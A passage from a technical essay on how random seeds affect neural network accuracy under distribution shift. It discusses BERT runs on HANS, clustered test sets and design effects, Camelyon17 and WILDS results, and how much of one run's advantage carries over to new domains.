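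Even without labels, disagreement divided by $2n$ gives an upper limit on the independent-errors variance. This holds whether or not the runs are calibrated, because one run can be right and the other wrong on an example only if their answers differ.

### Separate basins among the BERT runs

We can't tell from right and wrong answers on HANS whether the high-scoring and low-scoring BERT runs learned different things or just fell on opposite sides of a cut-off. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks at the weights of McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs.

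Their basic tool is a weighted average of two networks. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the full lists of weights of two runs, then $\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2$ is a new network on the straight line between them. The *barrier height* is the most by which the loss $L$ (the quantity that training minimises) on that line exceeds the corresponding average of the two runs' own losses:

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

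Two runs with no barrier between them lie in the same basin, a connected low region of the loss surface. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that runs fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights always end in the same basin.

Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst runs on the HANS sentences where word overlap misleads. The loss on ordinary MNLI data stayed low along the whole line between the weights of two runs from the same group, but it rose between a good run and a bad one. This rise, or barrier, adds information beyond the HANS scores because it appears on MNLI, where the runs are nearly tied. It also counts against the simplest cut-off explanation, because the standard classification loss is convex in the weights of the final layer, so two networks that differed only there could not have a barrier between them.

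A barrier can arise just because the neurons in two runs are numbered differently, which changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Juneja and colleagues looked for renumberings that would line the runs up better and found none, though they can't rule out having missed some.

They then compared runs beyond the ten extreme ones. They measured the largest barrier on any segment of the line between each pair, again using only MNLI data, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the runs into two groups. A run's position relative to the two groups predicted its HANS accuracy on the word-overlap sentences much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Some researchers associate sharper minima with poor generalisation.

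The smaller group did badly on these sentences, as a network that ignored word order would. But it tended to do better than the larger group on another part of HANS, which tests the mistaken rule that a sentence entails every clause inside it. Under that rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". So the two groups have different weaknesses, and an average over all of HANS would partly hide this difference.

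The same thing happened with BERT runs trained to spot duplicate questions. Juneja and colleagues also followed these groups during training. Runs near the border sometimes moved into the larger group, but runs near the centre of the smaller one became more firmly part of it, so stopping too early does not alone explain the weaker runs.

"Two types of solution" somewhat overstates the split between runs. Juneja and colleagues note that the relationship is continuous and that runs near the border show intermediate behavior. The best run scored only 55% on the word-overlap sentences, where guessing gives 50%, so the runs they call "generalizing" had hardly mastered syntax. The groups also differ in MNLI accuracy, consistent with the small excess estimated above, so the runs were not perfectly tied to begin with.

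### Where the runs diverge

Model stitching can locate a difference inside a network. It joins the early layers of one run to the later layers of another and measures how well the combination works. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, did this with the ten best and ten worst of the same BERT runs on the word-overlap sentences. They joined the pieces with no trained layer in between and tested the result on MNLI.

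Swapping early layers between any two runs barely reduced accuracy. Once more than three quarters of the layers came from the first run, accuracy fell noticeably if the two runs were from different groups, but hardly at all if they were from the same one. The runs therefore seem to process sentences interchangeably through most of the network and diverge near the end. A different cut-off in the final classifier would not explain why mixing the layers below it lowers accuracy on MNLI.

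Brown and colleagues conclude that the last layers determine whether a run uses syntax or word overlap. The stitching results don't show what these layers compute, because any difference that keeps one group's late layers from working with the other group's earlier layers would produce the same results. The paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they come from 190 pairs of only 20 runs. Brown and colleagues also left out the 80 runs in the middle, where the case for two distinct types is weakest.

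In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used all 100 runs. Using only MNLI sentences, they measured how far each run's internal activity was from that of the run with the best HANS accuracy. Runs that were further away tended to have lower HANS accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.46 to 0.57 depending on the measure of distance. Internal differences between seeds are therefore informative about behaviour under this shift.

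The approach did not work well on other tests. Ding and colleagues trained 100 smaller BERT models with various pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and found correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 on a test of antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 on a test of numerical reasoning. For 100 image classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.06. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little on these tests. Sampling noise adds to the problem, because no measurement of a network's internals could predict the part of its score that comes from the random choice of test examples. Subtracting $d/(2n)$ from the variance on each test would show how much variation there was to predict.

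### Two peaks on same-different images

If a training recipe can produce two distinct solutions, the accuracies of its runs might form two separate clusters. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) report something like this in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They took image networks pretrained with CLIP, which matches images with their captions, and fine-tuned them to decide whether two objects in a picture are identical. They then tested the networks on kinds of object that were absent from fine-tuning. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the order of the training images.

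A vision transformer fine-tuned on abstract squiggles reached nearly 100% accuracy on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs with four of five seeds, but the fifth did much worse on all three. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters, three seeds scored above 80% on every shifted set and two fell well below. Each test set had 6,400 images, so independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points. The real noise is larger because the images reuse only 100 objects, but it could hardly explain gaps this large.

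The same seeds did badly on all three shifted test sets. If the causes were unrelated across sets, one bad seed in five would be the same seed on all three only one time in 25, and two bad seeds in five would be the same pair only one time in 100. So whatever went wrong in those runs probably wasn't specific to one kind of object. But these were the only two of eight combinations of network and fine-tuning set with a gap on all three sets, so chance is a more likely explanation than those figures suggest. Five runs are also too few to establish that the scores have two peaks, since one low score among five could equally come from the tail of a single lopsided distribution.

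Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the order of the training images determines whether a run finds the solution that generalises. The low-scoring runs might instead have found that solution but misplaced the cut-off between "same" and "different". Their other results show that this can happen. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on photographs had a median accuracy of 50.1% on squiggles, no better than guessing, but its median AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, was 0.83, so it usually gave identical pairs higher "same" scores than different pairs. The AUC of each low-scoring run would help distinguish these explanations, but for these test sets Tartaglini and colleagues report only the median over the five seeds.

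## Test sets whose examples are correlated

McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from 30 templates, with 1,000 pairs per template. A *cluster* is a group of test examples with a common origin, such as one template, one reading passage or one burst of photographs. On a test set made up of clusters, Jordan's estimator can give a large excess variance that would mostly disappear on examples from new clusters.

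### Ten seeds on fifteen test sets

Zhou and colleagues trained eight language models with ten seeds each on the combined training data of SNLI and MNLI. They tested every run on three standard language-inference sets and twelve diagnostic ones, and split the variance for BERT-base into its independent and covariance parts. These are some of their results, with the last three columns in percentage points:

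| Test set | Examples | Mean accuracy | Spread | Independent part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9,815 | 84.7% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Natural sentences about quantities | 1,384 | 60.3% | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Negation stress test | 9,815 | 55.4% | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Word-overlap stress test | 9,815 | 59.6% | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 62.3% | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
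| Numerical stress test | 7,596 | 39.0% | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

The components are given as square roots, so they have to be squared before they add up to the total variance. On HANS and the numerical test, covariance between examples accounts for about 99% of that variance.

(The HANS spread is much smaller than the 17 points on subject-object swaps because it covers all 30 templates. On half of them the word-overlap rule gives the right answer, and nearly every run does well.)

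The variance on HANS is about 228 times what it would be if the examples were independent, but with 30,000 examples, an average correlation of just 0.008 between pairs is enough to produce this increase.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted the correlations between predictions on different examples. On MNLI, the correlations were all low. The HANS plot had clear square blocks of high correlation, each corresponding to one template, because the examples are ordered by template. However, they computed these correlations during training, so the blocks show which answers change together as a network learns. Differences between finished runs need not follow the same blocks.

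### Similar sentences or different networks?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the large covariances to examples that resemble one another. People build diagnostic sets with rules that produce sentences with much the same structure and vocabulary, so a network that changes its answer to one sentence changes its answer to the others. Zhou and colleagues recommend more diverse test sets, and natural sentences gave smaller covariances in their results.

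This seems to conflict with Jordan's proof that the average covariance between independently drawn examples is the variance of true accuracy. Applied to the HANS figures, his estimator gives a standard deviation of 1.51 points in true accuracy between runs, and the calculation does not use the similarity between sentences.

Zhou and colleagues agree that different seeds produce models with different performance. They chose the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from some point in training) using 80% of each diagnostic set, then tested it on the other 20%. The spread on HANS hardly changed, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. On the numerical test it fell from 3.49 to 2.64, and on the word-overlap test it rose from 0.88 to 2.70. So poor checkpoint selection doesn't explain the instability. But they don't mention keeping templates apart, and unless they did, both parts of HANS contain sentences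 from the same templates, so the experiment can't be used to judge how the runs would compare on new ones.

Similar sentences also don't produce a large spread on their own, because they can only magnify a difference that the runs already have. ESIM, an older network that Zhou and colleagues tested on the same 30,000 HANS examples, had a spread of only 0.15 points. Its mean accuracy was 49.9%, so it was probably answering "entailment" almost every time, whatever the seed.

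The HANS pair they use to illustrate similar examples is weaker evidence than it looks. It has the largest covariance of any pair, 0.278, but its two examples come from different templates and have opposite correct answers. A covariance of 0.278 is also the highest that ten runs can produce, and it occurs whenever five runs get both examples right and the other five get both wrong. Two unrelated examples that each split the runs in half will match this way one time in 252. HANS has about 450 million pairs, so many of them could tie for the largest covariance by chance.

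### Adding clusters to the model

Adding a separate term for clusters to the model resolves the conflict. Suppose a run's accuracy on a cluster is the sum of the average accuracy of all runs on that cluster, the run's general advantage, and an extra advantage that the run has only on that cluster. The variance of the general advantage is the *run component*, $\sigma_a^2$. The variance of the cluster-specific advantage is the *run-by-cluster component*, $\sigma_b^2$. The *residual*, $\sigma_e^2$, is the remaining variance in individual answers.

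The variance of overall accuracy is the average covariance over all ordered pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself. In HANS the pairs divide up like this:

| Pair | Share of all pairs | Covariance across runs |
|---|---|---|
| An example with itself | 1 in 30,000 | $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2$ |
| Two examples from one template | 3.33% | $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2$ |
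| Two examples from different templates | 96.67% | $\sigma_a^2$ |

The run component appears in every pair, the run-by-cluster component in one pair out of 30, and the residual in one out of 30,000. For $G$ clusters of equal size and $n$ examples in total, that gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

Jordan's estimator removes the residual and returns almost exactly $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2/G$. The source of new examples determines whether this is the variance of true accuracy.

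If new examples would come from the same 30 templates, with different nouns and verbs, then a run's cluster-specific advantages are part of its true accuracy. A run that does well on subject-object swaps will still do well on new swaps, and swaps will still make up a thirtieth of the test. If new examples would come from new templates, those advantages do not carry over, and the variance of true accuracy is only $\sigma_a^2$. Jordan's proof doesn't cover this second case, because the HANS examples are not independent draws from an unlimited supply of templates. Two such draws would almost never share a template, but one pair in 30 does in HANS.

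The covariance that Zhou and colleagues measured reflects a real difference between runs on these templates, but it may also be largely due to which templates the test happens to contain.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the run component has a standard deviation of 1 point, the run-by-cluster component 6 points and the residual 16 points, on a test with 30 templates of 1,000 sentences. The variance of accuracy is

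$$1 + \frac{36}{30} + \frac{256}{30{,}000} = 2.21$$

and the spread is 1.49 points, nearly what Zhou and colleagues found on HANS. The independent-errors baseline is about 0.1 points, which matches too.

If we retest a run that scored 3 points above average, using fresh sentences from the same templates, we should expect it to score 3.0 points above average, because $2.20/2.21$ of the variance carries over. On 30 new templates, we should expect a lead of only 1.4 points, because $1/2.21$, or 45%, of the variance carries over.

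Writing more sentences per template would not help, because the spread would still be 1.48 points with 100,000 sentences per template. Using 120 templates would reduce it to 1.14 points, close to the 1 point by which the runs differ in general.

Other combinations of components would produce the same total. A run component of zero and a run-by-cluster component of 8.2 points would also give a spread of about 1.5, and so would a run component of 1.5 with no run-by-cluster component. A run's lead on this test would not carry over to new templates at all in the first case, but would carry over fully in the second. Neither overall accuracy nor the split into independent and covariance parts that Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting can distinguish the two cases.

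### Using only pairs from different clusters

The last row of the table of pairs shows what to do. Two examples from different clusters have a covariance of $\sigma_a^2$, so the average over such pairs estimates the run component directly. If $V$ is the variance of overall accuracy across runs and $V_g$ is the variance of accuracy on cluster $g$ alone, then with equal cluster sizes the average is

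$$\hat\sigma_a^2 = \frac{G}{G-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_g V_g\right)$$

To see why, suppose each of the $G$ clusters has $m$ examples. The covariances over all pairs of examples add up to $n^2V$. Pairs within cluster $g$ contribute $m^2V_g$ of that, and $m^2G(G-1)$ pairs between clusters remain. Averaging the covariance over the remaining pairs gives Jordan's estimator with clusters in place of examples, so the same code works if it is given each run's accuracy on each cluster.

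The permutation test needs the same change. It should shuffle whole clusters among the runs, so that all 1,000 of a run's answers to a template move together. Shuffling single answers would break up the clusters and make chance variation look much too small.

The 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues allow a rough calculation with real numbers. They report the standard deviation across runs for each of the five templates where word overlap misleads (17, 18, 14, 15 and 1 points) and for the five together (12 points). If a run's results on different templates were unrelated, the standard deviation for the five together would be about 6.4 points. If they moved in perfect step it would be 13. The formula gives

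$$\hat\sigma_a^2 = \frac{5}{4}\left(144 - \frac{17^2 + 18^2 + 14^2 + 15^2 + 1^2}{25}\right) = 128$$

or a run component of about 11 points. Because the published 12 is rounded, anything from 10.7 to 12.0 would fit. The average variance on a single template is 207, which leaves a run-by-template component of about 9 points.

This run component is surprisingly large. A BERT run that handles swaps well also tends to do well on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions. Most of the covariance in this part of HANS is therefore between examples from different templates, so shared templates can't be its main explanation. This also fits Juneja and colleagues' finding that these runs fall into two loose groups.

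Five templates are a very small sample, and all of them test the same word-overlap rule with much the same vocabulary. The runs hardly differ on the passives, so a new template can behave quite differently from the rest. On sentences where the other two HANS rules mislead, the standard deviations are only 2 and 4 points. The estimate of 11 points is therefore a reasonable guess only for new word-overlap templates.

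Researchers also need many runs. With the invented components above, the true run variance is 1, and the standard error of its estimate would be about 1 with ten runs and about 0.3 with 100. Zhou and colleagues could not have settled the question for HANS with ten seeds, even by analysing every template separately.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, because it is cheaper to interview ten people in one street than ten people in ten towns. Let $m$ be the number of examples in each cluster and $\rho$ the correlation between two scores from the same cluster. If one score has variance $s^2$, the total for a cluster has variance $ms^2 + m(m-1)\rho s^2$, where independent scores would give $ms^2$. The ratio is the *design effect*:

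$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent examples that would be equally informative. It cannot be much larger than $G/\rho$, however many examples each cluster has.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much clustering widens the error bar on a language model's score. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM repeats each mathematics question in ten languages. The last three columns follow from Miller's figures, assuming equal cluster sizes:

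| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect | Implied $\rho$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but is worth about a third as many independent ones.

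These design effects apply to the score of one model, not to the spread between runs, because passages that are hard for every run don't add to that spread. Clustering increases the spread when a run that beats the others on one question about a passage also beats them on the rest. Miller's formula for comparing two models accounts for this by applying the cluster correction to the differences between their scores.

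Correlation between examples can drastically change the result of a paired comparison. In one of the hypothetical pairs above, only run A was right on 60 of 1,000 examples and only run B was right on 40, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.06. But if the examples come in clusters of 20, and in every cluster where the runs differ one is right on all 20 examples and the other is wrong on all 20, then A is ahead in three clusters and B in two. Five coin flips always split at least that unevenly, so the p-value is 1. The standard error of the 2-point gap rises from 1 point to 4.5.

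If the runs in a group have no general advantages over one another, the ratio $V/D$ of observed variance to the independent-errors baseline is the design effect for their differences. On HANS the ratio is 228 and $m$ is 1,000, so a correlation of 0.23 between sentences from the same template would explain the whole ratio, even with no correlation between templates. The duplicated CIFAR-10 images were a smaller example, with $m = 2$, $\rho = 1$ and a design effect of 2.

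### Few clusters and missing terms

Cluster corrections are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the usual minimum at about 50, because the standard corrections underestimate the variance with fewer clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. HANS has 30 templates, and the calculation for word overlap used five, so both are below the usual minimum.

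*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) similarly argues that intervals based on the central limit theorem fail on small tests with clustered questions. It favours a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy and estimates how much these accuracies vary around the overall one. Another option, implemented in the software library *evalci* (2026), is a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters.

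A mixed model, which estimates several variance components at once, is convenient when clusters differ in size. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits one to the results of six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. This mixed model has a term for each language model, each subject and each question, but no term for a language model being unusually good at one subject.

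Without that term, clustering can hardly affect the comparison between models. Mandujano Reyes gets a standard error of 1.30 points for the gap between two models, almost the same as the 1.28 from a paired test that ignores subjects. That standard error is reasonable for new questions from the same mix of subjects, but it is probably too small for new subjects, because real models are stronger in some subjects than others.

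A mixed model for training runs should include terms for run, cluster, run-by-cluster and example. The run and run-by-cluster components are the ones of interest. Mandujano Reyes also warns that such a model, fitted to weakly clustered right-or-wrong answers, can estimate its variance components as zero even when the clustering is real, so a zero estimate is worth checking against the simple formula for pairs from different clusters.

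### Photo bursts, corrupted copies and tissue slides

Image test sets have clusters too. The numbers in the following cases are invented.

A motion-triggered wildlife camera often takes several photographs within a few seconds. Suppose a test set has 6,000 photographs in 600 bursts of ten, and two runs typically disagree in correctness on 10% of them. The independent-errors baseline is $\sqrt{0.10/12{,}000}$, or 0.29 points. If the runs' errors have a correlation of 0.8 within a burst, the design effect is 8.2, and equally good runs would have a spread of 0.83 points. Someone who ignored the bursts would find about eight times the expected variance and wrongly conclude that some seeds had produced better networks than others. Keeping one photograph per burst would fix most of this problem and lose little information. Bursts from the same camera would still share a background, so a claim about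 new locations needs each camera treated as one cluster.

Corrupted copies are different because the clusters cross. If a test applies ten kinds of corruption to 5,000 photographs, each image shares its photograph with nine others and its corruption with 4,999 others. The variance then has two cluster terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{photo}}^2}{5{,}000} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{corruption}}^2}{10} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{50{,}000}$$

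With 5,000 photographs, the term for repeated photographs is likely to be tiny. The ten corruptions matter far more. D'Amour and colleagues found that the spread among the same 50 networks ranged from 0.3 points on brightness to 2.4 on pixelation, so a run's advantage may well depend on the type of corruption. To estimate how runs would compare on a new type, the calculation should use only pairs of images that differ in both photograph and corruption. Results for one corruption at one severity, like those D'Amour and colleagues report, use each photograph once and don't need the correction for repeated photographs.

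Pathology test sets can have the largest clusters. Researchers cut a high-magnification scan of each tissue slide into small patches, so 100 slides with 1,000 patches each give a test set of 100,000 images. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so a run that misreads the stain may get many of them wrong. If the correlation between errors on patches from the same slide is only 0.05, the design effect is 51 and the effective sample size is under 2,000. Cutting the same slides into smaller patches would barely increase the effective sample size.

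Slides may also be clustered by patient, and patients by hospital. The right level of clustering depends on what will be new when the network is used. Each patient is a cluster if the network will be used on new patients at the same hospital, and each hospital is a cluster if it will be used at new hospitals. In the second case, a test set from a single hospital has $G = 1$, and the formula for the run component divides by zero.

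## Conclusions from one or a few shifted domains

With enough test images from one new hospital, a researcher can determine very precisely which runs do well there, but more images from there won't help predict which runs would do well at another hospital.

### Ten runs at a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a tumour-detection dataset of small image patches from scans of lymph-node tissue. The patches come from five hospitals with different staining and scanning methods. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real distribution shifts, uses three of the hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing. *Era Splitting* (2023) reports 302,436 patches for training, 34,904 for validation and 85,054 for testing.

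Most WILDS results are averages over three seeds, but Camelyon17 has ten because its results vary so much. They also depend on which patches guide the choice of training settings and stopping point:

| Source of the validation patches | Accuracy at the training hospitals | Spread | Accuracy at the test hospital | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 98.7% | 0.1 points | 65.8% | 4.9 points |
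| Separate validation hospital | 93.2% | 5.2 | 70.3% | 6.4 |

In the first row, runs that are nearly tied at the training hospitals differ by several points at the new one. The comparison in the second row is less clean because those runs also differ at the training hospitals.

For 70.3% accuracy on 85,054 independent patches, the binomial standard deviation is 0.16 points. Sampling noise could produce a standard deviation of 6.4 points only if the patches carried as much information as about 51 independent ones. That isn't impossible, since patches from one slide look alike, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) mentions this similarity as a possible reason for the variation.

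The same paper tested many kinds of model on Camelyon17. Those with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one, and the scores still varied widely after averaging each model over ten runs. Averaging would reduce a seed spread of 6.4 points to about 2, so much of the remaining variation must come from differences between kinds of model.

The starting weights also seem to matter a lot. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) started from ten pretrained models and used six seeds for each. Average accuracy at the test hospital ranged from 60.2% to 78.5% across the ten models, but the reported variation between seeds never exceeded 0.2 points. The ten averages have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, close to the spread in WILDS. However, if the later training changed only a small part of each network, the six seeds had little chance to affect accuracy.

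### A general advantage or a local one

A run that scores 6 points above average at the test hospital may be better at reading unfamiliar slides in general, or it may just suit that hospital's stain. The model for clusters can separate these if each domain counts as a cluster. The run component $\sigma_a^2$ stays as it was, and the *run-by-domain component* $\sigma_d^2$, the variance of the extra advantage a run has on one particular domain, replaces the run-by-cluster component. For average accuracy over $K$ equally weighted domains,

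$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{K} + \text{sampling noise}$$

With $K = 1$, the scores determine only the sum $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_d^2$. A spread of 4.9 points could come entirely from general advantages or entirely from local ones, because the scores at that hospital would have the same distribution in both cases. Testing on a hundred times as many patches would cut the binomial noise from 0.16 points to 0.016, but it would not help distinguish the two explanations.

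As with new templates, the two components determine how much of a run's lead carries over to the next hospital. The expected share is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_d^2}$$

A second domain makes it possible to estimate this share. Only the general advantage contributes to the covariance between a run's true accuracies on two domains, so if the domains have equal variances, the share is the correlation between those accuracies. For Camelyon17, one could compare the runs' scores at the validation and test hospitals. But with ten runs, unrelated scores would produce a correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction about one time in 15.

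### Do good runs stay good under another shift?

Jordan also measured how the accuracies of his 1,000 ResNet-18 networks correlated between each of the ten pairs of his five test sets. The squared correlation was below 0.01 for nine pairs and 0.14 (a correlation of 0.37) for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Jordan suggests these two are related because both contain many sketch-like images.

As in the comparison of clean accuracy with ObjectNet, sampling noise could be hiding stronger relationships. It adds to the variance of each score, but if the noise on two test sets is unrelated, it adds nothing to their covariance. Let $\lambda$ be a score's excess variance divided by its observed variance. Then

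$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\lambda_X \lambda_Y}}$$

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this *correction for attenuation* in 1904.

The independent-errors variance is at most $0.25/n$, which gives a lower bound on $\lambda$. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 images, so the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points. Jordan's excess estimate is 0.257 points, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.57. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 0.28 for ImageNet-R, 0.19 for ObjectNet and 0.02 for ImageNet-V2.

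| Pair | Observed correlation | Correlation if the true one were perfect and noise were at its maximum | Largest corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R and Sketch | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| ObjectNet and Sketch | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| ObjectNet and ImageNet-R | below 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-V2 and Sketch | below 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

Test-set sampling noise can't explain the low correlations for ObjectNet and Sketch. Even allowing for chance in a sample of 1,000 runs, the true correlation is unlikely to be above 0.3. For ImageNet-V2, the noise may be large enough to hide a nearly perfect relationship, so the low correlation is uninformative.

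The correlation between ImageNet-R and Sketch may be much higher than the measured 0.37. If the noise variance is half its maximum on both sets, the corrected correlation is 0.66. Picking the best of 50 networks by Sketch score would gain between 0.15 and 0.29 points on ImageNet-R, but no more than about 0.03 on ObjectNet. How much of an advantage carries over depends on the pair of shifts, so a single run component describes these data poorly.

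D'Amour and colleagues also found weak correlations between different types of image corruption, and all their 95% intervals included zero. Sampling noise is a minor problem for most of those tests; for ResNet-50 on pixelation, contrast and motion blur, $\lambda$ is above 0.95. But even with 50 networks, an interval that includes zero can extend to about 0.5, so a moderate correlation between some corruption types is still quite possible.

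### Inputs outside the training data

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) distinguish two kinds of shift. An *in-support* shift contains only inputs that could reasonably have appeared in the training data, perhaps in different proportions. An *out-of-support* shift contains something new, such as night photographs for a network trained only on daytime ones.

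The theory that Jordan cited rests on their theorem about logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Suppose the training inputs do not vary in every possible direction. They then lie in a smaller space $W$, and gradient descent ends at the weights

$$\hat w = w^* + P_\perp w_{\text{init}}$$

Here $w^*$ depends only on the training data, and $P_\perp w_{\text{init}}$ is the part of the starting weights at right angles to $W$. Each training step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights. Those inputs all lie in $W$, so training cannot change $P_\perp w_{\text{init}}$.

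Suppose the first feature measures shape and the second measures a blue tint that is always zero in training. Every run learns a weight of 0.5 for shape. One run starts with a tint weight of 0.3 and another with −0.3, and training doesn't change either tint weight. On an untinted image with features (1, 0), both runs score 0.5. On a tinted image with features (1, 4), the first run scores $0.5 + 4 \times 0.3 = 1.7$ and the second scores $0.5 - 4 \times 0.3 = -0.7$, so they give opposite answers.

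The theorem also suggests why a run's advantage on one shifted domain might not carry over to another. Let $x_\perp$ and $z_\perp$ be the unfamiliar parts of two inputs, and suppose the starting weights are independent with variance $\tau^2$. Across seeds, the two inputs' scores have covariance $\tau^2\, x_\perp \cdot z_\perp$, which is large if the inputs are unfamiliar in the same way, as two drawings might be, and zero if their unfamiliar parts are orthogonal. This fits Jordan's pattern of correlations, though the formula describes scores rather than accuracies.

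Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their idea on pretraining, which changes the starting weights, but did not measure the spread between seeds. They compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch that had the same ordinary accuracy. Pretraining gave a substantial advantage on images that had an unseen tint or were upside down, but almost no advantage when only the class frequencies changed, or when a tint linked to particular classes in training was no longer linked to them in the test.

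On ImageNet-V2, the largest advantage among 55 pretrained networks was 1.8 points, while some gained much more on ImageNet-Sketch. However, shifts within the training support are hard to separate from shifts outside it. The researchers' automatic method put 8,080 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images outside the support, even though the set is meant to match ImageNet. They suggest that accuracy may be lower on ImageNet-V2 because its images are harder, not because they are unfamiliar.

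The theorem has a serious problem when applied literally to neural networks, because many training recipes use weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. In logistic regression, weight decay leaves only one best solution, so the seed has no effect on any input once training converges. Yet Jordan's ImageNet networks used weight decay and still differed from one another on drawings.

The theorem also implies that runs with the same starting weights end in the same place whatever order the examples come in, but Tartaglini and colleagues changed only the order of the training images and still saw large differences on shifted data. The looser idea that training leaves a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs poorly determined probably still holds, and several sources of randomness can then affect that behaviour. Training many networks from identical starting weights and testing them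 on drawings would show how much of the spread the starting weights cause.

### Benchmarks with more domains

WILDS also has datasets with many more test domains than Camelyon17. These results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses:

| Dataset | What is new in the shifted test | Measure | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 48 wildlife cameras | Accuracy | 75.7% (0.3) | 71.6% (2.5) |
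| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 57.4% (0.2) | 32.8% (0.5) |
| Py150 | Unseen code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% (0.4) | 67.9% (0.1) |

The spread is larger on the shifted data for iWildCam and FMoW, but smaller for Py150. Three runs are too few to estimate any one spread precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the iWildCam spread of 2.5 points is 1.3 to almost 16.

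iWildCam is a much better basis than Camelyon17 for conclusions about new domains, because *WILDS* assigned the cameras to training and testing at random. But 48 cameras may be worth fewer than 48 equal domains. The number of photographs per camera in the whole dataset ranges from 1 to 8,494. If the largest camera were in the test set, it would supply a fifth of the 42,791 test photographs. The run-by-domain term would then be at least as large as with only 19 equally weighted cameras. Averaging accuracy within each camera first would avoid this, at the cost of noisy scores for cameras with few photographs.

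In PovertyMap, where models predict wealth from satellite images, the correlation on shifted data has a standard deviation of 0.07 across five results. Each result comes from a different division of the data, so the standard deviation includes differences between countries as well as the effect of the seed.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks, and held out one domain at a time while training on the others. It repeated the whole study three times with new starting weights, data splits and searches over training settings, for a total of 45,900 networks. Its standard errors therefore also combine several sources of variation, including the search as well as the seed. Multiplying them by $\sqrt{3}$ gives the standard deviation between repetitions.

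*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and seeds do not reproduce the published results, because they lead to different settings in the search.

Three of the study's datasets, PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, have four domains each, and DomainNet has six. Repeating the study with new seeds adds runs but no domains. The study also trains a new network for each held-out domain and never tests the same network on two unfamiliar domains, so it can't show whether a run that does well on one would also do well on another.

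### Error bars from a handful of domains

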